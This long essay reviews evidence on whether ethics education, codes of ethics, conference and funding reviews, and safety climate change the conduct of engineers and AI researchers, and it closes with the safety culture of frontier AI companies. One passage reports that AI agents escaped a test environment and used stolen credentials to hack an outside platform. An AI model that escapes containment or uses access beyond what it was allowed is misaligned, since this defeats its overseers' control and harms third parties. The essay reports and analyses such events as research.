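Engineers who remembered training in their responsibilities to public welfare were much less inclined to call the problem irrelevant to their work, scoring up to a full point lower on a five-point scale. The results on reporting are far weaker, and none of the six passes the 5% significance threshold. Cech and Finelli describe trained engineers as more comfortable with reporting, but they rely on a looser 10% threshold because the sample was small. Only about 23 of the engineers remembered any such training.

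So if training had an effect, it was mainly on whether engineers accepted the problem as theirs. The study can't show whether they would have noticed the problem on their own, because the scenario described it. I would also be wrong to treat "this happens all the time" as complacent.

 An engineer who agrees with that statement may have watched several bosses do it and be quite ready to report the next one.

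Engineers were more uncomfortable about reporting in the disability version of the story (by 0.64 points) and the harassment version (by 0.97 points) than in the toxic materials version. Those gaps are larger than any link between training and comfort with reporting. The problem an engineer has to report, and how she expects colleagues to react, may therefore matter more than whether she took an ethics class.

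### Noticing and acting at work

For the larger survey, reported in *Learning to prioritize the public good*, Cech and Finelli (2024) asked a representative sample of more than 500 practicing US engineers about real events. According to The Conversation, engineers who had been trained in their public-welfare responsibilities in engineering classes were 30% more likely than those without this training to have noticed an ethical issue at their workplace, and 52% more likely to have taken action. They were also more likely to understand their duty to protect public health and safety and to see social consequences as important in their own jobs.

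These percentages are relative, so their practical meaning depends on how common such issues are. Over a quarter of the engineers had encountered a concerning ethical situation at work, and about a third had received this training in their engineering programs. If 26% of all the engineers had noticed an issue, "30% more likely" would mean about 31% of trained engineers and 24% of the others. That would be a useful difference, but most trained engineers still wouldn't have noticed an issue.

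The 52% figure can be read in two ways. If it compares all trained engineers with all untrained ones, most of the extra action comes from noticing more problems, because people can't act on problems they haven't seen. Among engineers who noticed an issue, the trained ones would then be only about 17% more likely to act (1.52 divided by 1.30). If the figure covers only engineers who noticed an issue, training is much more strongly linked to action itself. The first reading would be a reason to teach students to spot problems, and the second would suggest that existing courses already help people speak up.

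The survey depends on engineers' memories of classes they may have taken decades ago. Suppose two engineers attended the same lecture on public safety. One later finds that her company is hiding test failures and remembers the lecture. The other has an uneventful career and forgets it. The survey would count one trained engineer who noticed a problem and one untrained engineer who didn't, even though both had the same training. Someone who cared about the public before college is also more likely to choose an ethics elective, remember it and raise objections at work.

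The kind of job could produce the same pattern. Civil engineers, for example, may be taught more about public safety than software engineers and also do work in which hazards are easier to recognize. Comparing engineers in the same field and with the same type of employer would help separate the effect of teaching from the effect of the job, but it would not correct for selective memory.

Cech and Finelli used a hypothetical case in their 2022 study partly to avoid the memory problem. This keeps a real dilemma at work from influencing both answers, but people who care more may still remember more of their classes.

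One finding does count in favor of their explanation. Training at work, in professional societies or in other parts of college had comparatively little connection with engineers' answers. If engineers who care about the public simply remember more training of every kind, their answers should have been linked to these kinds of training too. Training from professional societies is an especially good test because engineers usually choose to take it, so self-selection should be strongest there.

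This isn't decisive, since few engineers may have had training from a society, and weak links are hard to detect in small groups. Small numbers are less of a problem for workplace training, which is common. *Left on their Own* reports that 46% had received it and that it didn't significantly improve their awareness of their responsibilities. Cech suggests that companies have little reason to offer training that leads engineers to question the company's work. Some of the Michigan master's students had taken such training during internships, and one remembered it as something he "had to do".

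Better data could answer much of the question of whether ethics teaching changes engineers. University records show who took which courses, so researchers wouldn't need to rely on graduates' memories. When a program makes an ethics course compulsory, researchers could compare the last students who didn't have to take it with the first who did. The two groups would have much the same values and jobs, so a later difference in how often they report problems would be strong evidence that the course caused it.

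### An experiment that recorded behavior

Outside engineering, a controlled study has shown that an ethics class can change what students do. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, assigned 1,332 philosophy students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Students read one article, could watch a video and had a 50-minute discussion. The researchers then examined campus restaurant receipts for 495 of them. The share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52% among the others.

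This is stronger evidence than anything in the engineering studies, because it had a comparison group and didn't depend on what students said about themselves. But buying a different lunch involves almost no sacrifice and needs nobody's permission, while an engineer who reports her boss risks her job and may be ignored. The result makes it more plausible that teaching could change small professional choices, like adding darker-skinned faces to a test set, but it is much weaker evidence about whether teaching would lead anyone to blow the whistle.

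Engineering and computing instructors could run similar experiments fairly easily by teaching an ethics module to half the sections of a course and then giving every section the same project, with a privacy flaw hidden in the starting code. The share of students who mention the flaw would measure how many noticed it, and the share who fix it or tell the instructor would measure how many acted on it. Abdalla and colleagues found that most evaluations rely on self-reported interest, and that in only a few did researchers observe students applying what they learned in realistic situations.

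### How long the effects last

Horton and colleagues' 2023 follow-up is one of the few studies of what happens after the course ends. Students' interest and confidence scores dropped between semesters. Another module in the next semester brought the scores back up, but only to their earlier level. If each module built on the last, as Grosz and colleagues hoped, scores should have ended up higher each time.

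That pattern suggests a module works more like a reminder than a source of lasting change, at least for interest and confidence. Reminders can still be useful. Pilots go through checklists before every flight because knowing the steps isn't enough. But an engineer stops getting modules when she graduates, and if the effect fades within months, her employer would have to supply the reminders. Current employer training doesn't seem to do this.

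By contrast, Cech and Finelli's survey suggests a long-lasting effect, since many of the engineers had left college long before. Both results could be true if a semester-long course has effects that a single module doesn't, or if college training matters mainly to engineers who later run into a problem. The survey's apparent effect could also come from differences in what the engineers remember.

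The job search is an early test of whether ethics lessons carry over from the classroom. The students in Abdalla and colleagues' survey all attended schools that taught some AI ethics, but they still ranked ethical concerns last when choosing employers. The survey had no comparison group of students without such teaching, so it can't show whether the teaching made any difference.

The University of Michigan reports that Cech and Finelli are now following recent engineering graduates into the workforce to see how well their education prepared them. Asking graduates about their training soon after they finish should reduce errors in recall. It would help even more if the study recorded this training before any of them faced an ethical problem at work, and if it followed those who tried to raise one and were told to drop it.

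## Whether workplace and publication rules change conduct

Employers, funders and conferences can change their rules much faster than colleges can change their students. Several have tried, and most of their measures get people to write about harm. There is less evidence that these measures change what people build or study. The more promising results come from places where someone with power over the work reads what people write and can ask them to improve it.

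### Showing developers a code of ethics

The easiest measure is to give people a code of ethics. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether this affects decisions, using 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. All participants then said what they would do in 11 scenarios, choosing between two actions or answering "unsure".

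The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software cut a diesel car's pollution only when it detected an emissions test. Of the 49 professionals who saw the code, 21 (43%) said they would write the test-evading software. So did 21 of the 56 who didn't see it (38%).

These groups are too small to rule out a useful effect. The figures are compatible with the code lowering the share willing to cheat by 13 percentage points or raising it by 24. The comparison group had also just read that their new employer had strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared the code with a vaguer reminder rather than with no reminder. Still, around two in five of the professionals chose to cheat even though they had no salary at stake and nobody to disappoint.

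None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen case would write the software, while 12 of the other 44 would. Students may find a real disaster easier to apply than a principle, but those who follow the news may also differ in other ways. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, so the professionals' answers can't settle whether knowing about it made the difference.

McNamara and colleagues based their design on a 1998 experiment with business students, which also found no effect. Several experiments in other fields found that people with a code of ethics made fewer unethical choices. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication with software developers.

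Luegenbiehl and Davis argue that a code helps an engineer refuse because she can expect her colleagues to follow it too. The result doesn't refute this argument, because someone who reads a code alone before a questionnaire has no reason to expect colleagues to follow it.

### What researchers wrote for NeurIPS

In 2020, the machine learning conference NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement on the work's possible consequences for society, both good and bad. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analyzed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. Researchers effectively opted out in about 10% of papers, which the organizers allowed for very theoretical work. The share was a quarter for theory papers and 2% for papers on applications.

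Statements contained an average of 4.6 synonyms for "positive" and 3.6 for "negative". The measure is crude, because an author can describe a benefit to patients without using any such word, but it suggests authors preferred to talk about benefits. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad, 2020) reports a survey of researchers about the requirement. According to Ashurst and colleagues, the vast majority of respondents spent less than two hours on their statement, just under half spent less than one hour, and 16% asked anyone outside the team for help.

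Some authors did far more. The longest statement, in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words long and covered misuse, fairness and energy use. Several of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis. So the requirement gave researchers who wanted to examine harms a place to publish their findings, but others could satisfy it with a sentence. As Ashurst and colleagues point out, the statements didn't have to meet any standard of quality.

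We can't tell from the statements whether anyone changed a project, because most authors had presumably finished their experiments before writing them. To detect an effect on the research itself, we would need to compare projects begun before and after the rule, and one year of finished papers doesn't allow that.

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement after a year, explaining that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they discussed it. From 2021, according to Blodgett, Diakopoulos and colleagues (2022), the conference encouraged a statement on negative impacts without requiring one, gave authors a checklist and ethics guidelines, and revised its ethics review process.

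The current rules in the NeurIPS (2026) handbook are similar. Authors must complete a checklist that covers reproducibility, research ethics and effects on society. They should consider possible harms but don't need a separate section on them. NeurIPS tells reviewers that answering "no" to a checklist question is usually not a reason to reject a paper, and that they should reward authors for being open about harms. This makes it safer for authors to be honest, but it also means they lose little if they ignore the question.

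Reviewers can also flag a paper that may violate the conference's code of ethics, which rules out, for example, research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. Ethics reviewers then comment on the paper. They can't reject it, but the program chairs can in extreme cases.

### What happens after a reviewer objects

An ethics flag is a stronger test than a statement, because someone has raised a specific problem. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, examined what authors did after their papers were flagged at ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, which publishes reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. They found 2,498 submissions with ethics flags from 2022 to 2026. Of these, 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn, and the team traced 446 to a later public version.

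In 217 of the 446, the authors had changed nothing related to the concern. In another 153, they had mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a paragraph on limitations. They had changed their methods or procedures in only 76 (17%), for example by removing details that identified people, adding safety tests or restricting access to their data.

The flags probably didn't cause all 76 changes, since projects develop between submissions anyway, and the study had no comparison group of unflagged papers. But the study leaves out authors who abandoned a project because of a flag, and the 641 flagged papers that weren't rejected or withdrawn. Some of those papers' authors may have fixed the problem to get accepted.

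New wording can also be the right response. If participants gave consent but a reviewer can't tell, the authors only need to add a sentence. Nishi and colleagues read the full review history of 25 cases, and in six the relevant practice was in place before the case was flagged.

More worryingly, authors in the same histories often made partial concessions on ethics while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. Usually only one of a paper's three to five reviewers had raised the concern, so there was a fair chance that the next conference's reviewers wouldn't. Three authors agreed to interviews, and one said peer reviews were "mostly to filter out papers". Authors like this one accept that reviewers decide what gets published but don't think reviewers should influence which topics they study.

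Nishi and colleagues suggest that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper, and that an independent ethics reviewer reconsider the concern. A mistaken flag would then follow the paper between conferences, but authors could dispute it, and the new reviewer wouldn't have to accept the first one's verdict. Nishi and colleagues also want conferences to review ethics before researchers collect their data, which is roughly what Stanford University has tried with grants.

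### Making research money depend on an ethics review

Ethics boards at US universities protect the people who take part in a study. Under federal rules, they should not consider the long-range effects of applying what researchers learn. As a result, much AI research never needs their approval. In 2020, Stanford created a separate Ethics and Society Review for proposals to a large AI grant program. Applicants describe their project's risks to society and what they will do about them. If the program selects a project for funding, at least two faculty members from different fields comment on its risks, and the researchers get no money until the process is complete.

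In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe the first year, when the panel reviewed six large proposals and 35 small ones. It asked all six large teams and ten of the small ones to respond to its concerns. Three of the small teams needed more than one round, but the panel eventually supported every project. On 26 of the 35 small proposals, panelists raised a risk that the researchers hadn't mentioned.

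One team planned to build AI tutors that would learn to keep students engaged over the long term. The panel pointed out that the tutors could succeed by focusing on the students easiest to retain and neglecting those most likely to drop out. The researchers agreed to work with experts in educational equity throughout the project. The panel also asked whether the tutor would replace teachers, and the researchers promised to design it on the assumption that a teacher would be in the room.

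Another team wanted to use a sensor to measure stress at work. The researchers warned that oppressive employers could misuse the technology, but promised only to take privacy seriously, so the panel asked which design features would reduce the risk. After two rounds, the researchers promised that all their papers would explain the system's privacy protections and why they matter. That might influence others who build such systems, but the promise alone affects the team's papers more than the design of its sensor.

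When Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the small projects, 58% of those who replied said the review had influenced their project's design. Because only 23 projects were represented, the true figure could be between 37% and 77%, according to the journal version, *Ethics and Society Review*. Interviews with 16 researchers help clarify what "influenced" meant. Four named a concrete change they had made, and one of these had reorganized the whole project around privacy. Six said it was too early to tell, and five reported no change. The last said the panel's comments came too late because the data had already been collected.

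All the researchers surveyed were willing to go through the process again, but 37% of those whom the panel hadn't asked for changes would do so only if the program required it. A voluntary review would probably lose many of them. One engineer said the team spent two hours thinking of bad uses for their technology because they knew a panel would read the statement and didn't want to be embarrassed by missing an obvious one. The review got this team to look for problems, even if it didn't make them more concerned about the public.

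Bernstein and colleagues did not measure what researchers did before the review and had no comparison group. A few participants had applied because of the review, so they were probably more interested in ethics than most.

By November 2024, the review had covered more than 160 proposals, according to a submission to the National Science Foundation from the people who run the review (Stanford HAI, 2024). In one project, researchers developing an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals are toxic realized that someone could use it to design poisons. They offered to publicize its proper uses and monitor how people used it. The panel wanted more, so the team consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the panel for help.

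This is good evidence that a review can make researchers recognize a hazard and start dealing with it. Neither account reports how many teams later kept their promises. Stanford may be able to find out, because it planned to check through annual grant reports. Outside reviewers could compare each promise with the finished software or dataset.

### Templates for researchers in companies

Companies can ask similar questions without involving a funder. In *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2024) interviewed 25 computing researchers with industry experience and developed an impact-assessment template with them and 16 experts. Researchers use it to consider who might use or be affected by their work, how it could cause harm even when people use it as intended, and what they could do about the most serious risks.

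Fifteen research interns at a large US technology company then tried the template on their own projects for a week, spending an average of 81 minutes on it. Twelve said it had convinced them, or convinced them further, that they should deal with the possible harms of their research. One had assumed that a tool for blind people could have no negative effects, but found some while filling in the template and planned to change the design.

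But eight of the 15 interns were neutral or negative about using the template again, mostly because it was long or didn't suit their field. As a group, the interns rated it higher for helping them draft an impact statement (4.40 out of 5) than for helping them prepare ways to reduce harm (3.67). The study ended after a week, had no comparison group and relied on what the interns said, so it can't show whether the planned redesign happened. One intern said they would fill in the template if the team were going to discuss it in a meeting, but perhaps not otherwise.

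The interviews suggest that a better form may not be enough, because it can't give researchers the power to delay a release. One junior researcher worried about people misusing a face-swapping algorithm, but kept quiet to avoid being "a buzz killer" when the manager was excited. Another researcher's team had built a computer vision system that treated gender as binary. They wanted to fix it before release, but the product manager pressed them to hurry. A third found that by the time a paper on a model's limitations came out, the product team had already built the model into new features. Of the 25 interviewees, 23 also confused harm to society with research integrity or the protection of study participants, a confusion that a better form can clear up.

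### Design tasks that raise social questions

All these measures add a separate ethics step to the work. Katie Shilton, who studies ethics in technology design, looked for moments when ordinary work raised ethical questions. For *Values Levers* (2013), she observed a university laboratory developing ways to collect data with people's mobile phones. She uses the term *values levers* for routine practices that get a team talking about social values and help it agree to treat them as design requirements.

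Internal testing started conversations about privacy because team members carried the phones themselves and saw how much the data revealed about their own days. Technical limits did too, since a team that has to save storage or battery power already has a reason to ask which data it needs. Working with people from other disciplines and preparing for ethics approval also started these conversations.

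Including affected people in design discussions could counter disengagement better than a separate ethics form. If engineers believe that social questions aren't real engineering, a form confirms that belief because it arrives separately from the technical work. A discussion of how long to store location data is plainly about the design. It also happens while the design is still easy to change, and nobody has to accuse a colleague of not caring. Ethical fading seems less likely too, because the person affected is present.

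The evidence comes from one academic laboratory. Shilton was there partly to raise ethical questions herself, so some of the conversations might not have happened without her. She studied how discussions led to design decisions, but didn't compare the laboratory with similar teams that lacked these practices.

Internal testing also reveals only the problems that affect the testers. The all-white team that built face-recognition software for autistic children could have tried it on themselves every day without discovering that it failed on darker skin. Testing every version on people from outside the lab would have been more useful.

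Shilton and Daniel Greene later analyzed online forums for app developers and found that a gatekeeper can also prompt these discussions. Apple decides which apps can enter its store, so iPhone developers discussed privacy as they tried to work out what Apple's policies required. This drew in developers who might otherwise have ignored privacy, but it also encouraged them to treat privacy as whatever Apple would approve, a risk that checklists share.

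### Reporting mistakes in aviation

Aviation has spent decades on the related problem of getting people to report danger when the report may count against them. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had nearly made the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines.

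The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded by creating a national system for reporting incidents. Pilots might not confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA has collected the reports since 1976. Its staff remove the names, look for hazards and send out warnings. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within ten days, the FAA generally won't penalize them, even if it learns of the violation some other way. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

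Some of the clearest numbers on whether such rules change conduct come from Denmark, which in 2001 made reporting safety problems compulsory for aviation staff, but also confidential and free of punishment. Naviair, which runs the country's air traffic control, received 15 reports from controllers the year before the change and about 980 in the first year after it. The increase was too large and sudden to be explained by controllers becoming more careless or more conscientious. They had presumably been noticing most of these problems before without reporting them.

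The law both required reports and protected the people who made them, so we can't tell how much each part contributed. It is also harder to show that reporting prevents crashes, because fatal accidents are rare and aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. The Danish figures do show that people who had stayed silent can start reporting very quickly when the consequences of speaking up change.

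### Safety climate

Safety climate is workers' shared view of how much safety really matters where they work, especially when it competes with speed. Researchers usually measure it with questionnaires, asking workers, for example, whether their supervisor still insists on safety rules when work falls behind schedule.

In a 2009 meta-analysis of workplace safety studies, Christian and colleagues found that how safely workers behaved was most strongly linked to their own knowledge and motivation, while accidents and injuries were most strongly linked to the safety climate of the whole group. This fits the idea that a careful person can still get hurt, or hurt someone, if the rest of the team doesn't work safely.

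But a poor climate may partly result from accidents. Another meta-analysis, by Beus and colleagues in 2010, found that past injuries predicted an organization's safety climate better than its climate predicted later injuries. Workers who have just seen a colleague get hurt will naturally conclude that management doesn't care much about safety. Companies with a poor climate may also look safer than they are, because their workers report a smaller share of their accidents.

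Experiments avoid much of this problem. In a 2014 study, Dov Zohar and Tal Polachek randomly chose some supervisors to receive two individual feedback sessions. The feedback came from seven to nine of each supervisor's workers, who described what the supervisor had talked about in their most recent conversation. Supervisors could then see how often they mentioned safety alongside production. Over the following weeks, safety climate and scores on independent safety audits improved in their groups, but not in the groups whose supervisors got no feedback. In an earlier experiment by Zohar, similar feedback was followed by fewer minor injuries and more use of earplugs.

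This experiment is better evidence than any of the studies of AI research, because it had a comparison group and measured more than what people said about themselves. It changed what supervisors talked about rather than trying to make workers care more, and the workers seem to have drawn their own conclusions about what the job required.

### What AI development shares with these workplaces

The AI researchers Deng and colleagues interviewed also took cues from their supervisors. The junior researcher who stayed quiet about face-swapping had learned from a manager's excitement what was welcome. A company could copy Zohar's method cheaply by asking team members each week what their manager last discussed with them and showing the manager the answers.

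AI companies also have plenty of near misses to learn from, such as a model that does something dangerous in testing or a harmful feature caught just before release. They can often run the same system again on the same input, whereas nobody can repeat a flight. And because many products depend on a small number of models, a warning about one model could help many companies, just as a warning about one type of aircraft helps many airlines.

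The biggest difference between AI development and repair work or aviation is who gets hurt by a mistake. A repair worker who doesn't wear earplugs damages his own hearing, and a pilot is on the plane if it crashes. AI developers rarely suffer from their own mistakes, so they have less personal reason to welcome a safety rule or report a problem.

The FAA's bargain with pilots would also be hard to copy. The agency that protects pilots is the one that can suspend their licenses. Most AI developers have no license to lose and are more likely to fear a manager or the loss of a visa, as Widder and his colleagues found. A regulator could promise not to fine a company for problems it reports, but the company could still punish the engineer who found them. Preventing this would take whistleblower protection or an employer that keeps its own promise not to retaliate.

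Incidents are also easier to identify in aviation, because controllers know how far apart two aircraft must stay. AI developers have no similar standard for deciding when a biased translation or a chatbot's flattery of a troubled user counts as an incident. They would need to agree on what to report before they could compare numbers between companies, and someone outside those companies would need to collect the reports and have the authority to act on them.

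Zohar could count injuries and inspect workplaces within weeks, but harm from an AI system may take years to appear and may fall on people the company never hears from. Managers could therefore improve every score on a safety-climate survey without knowing whether anyone was safer. They could get earlier evidence by planting a known flaw in a few products before internal review, then recording how many teams find it, how many report it, and whether they delay the release until it is fixed.

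## Safety culture inside frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models, are unusual in that many of the people building the systems are openly worried about them. This fits badly with a direct application of Cech's finding to these companies. That argument holds that engineering education lowers concern for the public, and that the people who build frontier AI had that education. It adds that developers who care less take fewer precautions, so the companies would be safer if their staff cared more. Each part of this argument is also weaker than it looks.

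### From the classroom to the AI company

The claim about education rests mainly on a study of four Massachusetts colleges, where students' concern fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Howland and her colleagues found almost no change at four other universities, and neither study could isolate the effect of engineering courses.

Even if engineering courses do lower students' concern about the social consequences of their work, frontier AI companies don't hire typical engineering graduates. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who now runs Anthropic, recalls starting his career as a biologist. He says many people joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice.

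Hiring can easily outweigh a small effect of education. Suppose concern follows a bell curve among applicants and a company hires only from the more concerned half. Its new staff will average about 0.8 standard deviations above the average applicant, which is three times the decline Cech found. Hiring could also lower the average concern among staff if the people most worried about AI refuse to apply.

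There is some direct evidence of concern among staff. *Pacing the Frontier*, which employees signed in July 2026, warned that AI capabilities could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Signing required little of them, since the statement only asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. The number of signatures also doesn't show what share of employees agree. But the statement does show that some people with power in these companies are worried.

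Low concern probably weakens safety somewhat, since workers' own motivation is linked to how safely they behave. But more concern wouldn't necessarily fix the problem. The Thiokol engineers were concerned about the O-rings, and *Challenger* still launched. If an AI company's leaders already worry about the risks and build the systems anyway, hiring more people who share that worry may not change what the company does.

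### Why worried people keep building

Amodei builds AI because he thinks how risky it is depends on how people build it. He believes a careful company can make the whole industry safer by developing safety methods that others adopt and by showing that responsible practices are possible. He calls this the "Race to the Top". When candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few do, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He also argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that its benefits for medicine and poverty reduction will be enormous.

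Others stay for less hopeful reasons. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on the July statement that going slower would give people much-needed time, but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his resignation statement, in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Coxon told *Time* that his former colleagues had an attitude of "almost resignation". He said they had accepted the race and tried to make their own work as safe as possible, even if they thought there was a decent chance that everything would spiral out of control.

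This resignation is closer to disengagement than Amodei's argument is. A researcher who thinks this way cares about the public and sees the danger, but accepts responsibility only for her own part of the project. She may be right that she can't stop the race by herself. The engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed couldn't control a whole supply chain either, and they concluded that harm was somebody else's problem.

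The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make today's AI possible, wants employees who prioritize safety to quit. But in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he acknowledges real reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources that outsiders lack (Bengio, 2026).

### Excuse or sound judgment?

The argument "If we don't build it, someone less careful will" could be what Bandura calls moral justification, the use of a worthy purpose as an excuse. Bengio says he did something similar for years, playing down warnings about AI because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm.

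*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) explains how motivated reasoning could affect a whole company. Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic before quitting in the late summer of 2026, believes the company's founders were sincere but thinks their argument gave staff a reason to keep a low opinion of competitors. The more trustworthy OpenAI seems, the harder it is to justify racing against it, which is uncomfortable for people who see themselves as altruists. Zarkesh didn't recognize the full extent of this reasoning until after leaving.

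Zarkesh also says the argument came to justify more over time. Anthropic's leaders were at first unsure whether to do research on making AI more capable. Then they aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Eventually they came to think it desirable to push toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. The company also dropped a commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions. This is a little like the gradual acceptance of O-ring damage before *Challenger*. Amodei would presumably dispute the comparison, since he calls it dangerous to let AI build its own successors without human intervention and wants a legal speed limit to prevent it.

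Bengio adds that each American company claims to be the only one that would deploy the technology morally. At most one of them can be right, so at least some of their staff are wrong. But they could all be more careful than an authoritarian government, which would be enough to support part of Amodei's case.

Someone who honestly concludes that a careful company lowers the overall risk is arguably exercising sound judgment rather than morally disengaging, even if the conclusion is mistaken. The conclusion could also be correct. Suppose a company's safety methods would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20% across the industry, but competition from the company speeds everyone up and raises the risk by 25%. The two effects cancel, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. If competition raises the risk by only 10%, the company lowers the risk overall, and if it raises it by 40%, the company makes the risk worse.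 Nobody has measured either effect, so well-informed people can disagree without deceiving themselves.

The argument is also stronger for some jobs than for others. A researcher who studies how to detect deceptive models can plausibly say that the company would be more dangerous without her. A pretraining researcher has to argue that her replacement would be worse, or that her company's lead is worth the extra speed. Even the safety researcher may have less influence than she hopes. Bengio argues that safety efforts at these companies aren't slowing the race enough, because they sometimes conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to ship.

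Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, raises a good objection to the part about speed. Amodei admits that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, and that being ahead accelerates the field. So a company can get some of the benefits of setting a good example without building the most powerful models. Mowshowitz likes the recruitment story but worries that some candidates may praise a practice because they think it will help them get hired, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters.

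It would help to know in advance what evidence would make a company stop. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if its leaders no longer believed that building AI safely was possible. That condition offers little protection against motivated reasoning, which changes what people believe. A commitment to stop if a model failed a particular test run by outsiders would be harder to reinterpret.

Researchers could also run an experiment in which they describe a decision, such as releasing a model before finishing its safety tests, to staff at several companies and randomly attribute it to their own employer or a rival. Staff who judge the decision on its merits should give similar answers in both cases, unless they can point to a relevant difference between the companies. If they defend their own employer much more often, they are probably using its worthy purpose as an excuse.

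### Three researchers lose their jobs

Since the summer of 2026, several events have given outsiders a glimpse of how these companies treat concerns. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to hack into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

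In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' open letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI, and had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

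Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. To judge the case, outsiders would need to know what the researchers shared, what the rules allowed, and whether OpenAI also fires people for similar mistakes made for commercial reasons. OpenAI hasn't said publicly what the researchers shared.

The firings could affect the company's safety culture whoever is right. The letter warned of a chilling effect on open disagreement, a fear that Dent (2026) also reports in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. A colleague who doesn't know exactly what the three were fired for can't tell which conversations with an outside evaluator are safe, so she may avoid them all. To reduce this risk without discussing the individuals, OpenAI could publish examples of what staff may tell METR. It could also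 check whether employees raised fewer concerns after October.

### Fears about unreleased models

Mills reported in November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' most powerful internal models can be released safely (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). Some think researchers can fix the problem, while others say the companies should stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Several employees said executives did not understand how severe the risks were.

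OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. The point about internal models is important because a company could look cautious by withholding a model while using it to speed up its own research, which might be the more dangerous use.

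The report is good evidence that the debate exists, but it doesn't reliably show how many people hold each view. It relies on "more than two dozen sources", some of them outside the companies. If the two companies had 10,000 employees in total, two dozen would be about a quarter of 1%. The sources can describe their colleagues' opinions, but people tend to talk most with those who agree with them. Employees who think everything is going well also have little reason to talk to journalists.

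News coverage also affects which departures the public hears about. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, calls Coxon's departure "a fairly innocuous event", one more researcher quitting over safety, and says it drew such enormous attention partly because "fear sells". The bias could also run the other way, since employees who saw the OpenAI firings may be too scared to talk to anyone. Without a random sample of staff, we can't tell which effect is larger.

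### A six-week delay

Anthropic's decision to postpone a training run is the clearest recent case of a company acting on its stated worries. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the relevant passage from Amodei's essay. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay, which he calls "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

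In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect. Anthropic didn't stop its other research, so its staff can presumably make up much of the lost time by finding better methods.

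Lifland expects more from another of Anthropic's commitments, an experiment in waiting 14 days before using a new model for AI research and development. He estimates that if the company kept this up while AI increasingly sped up its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which Lifland estimates would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

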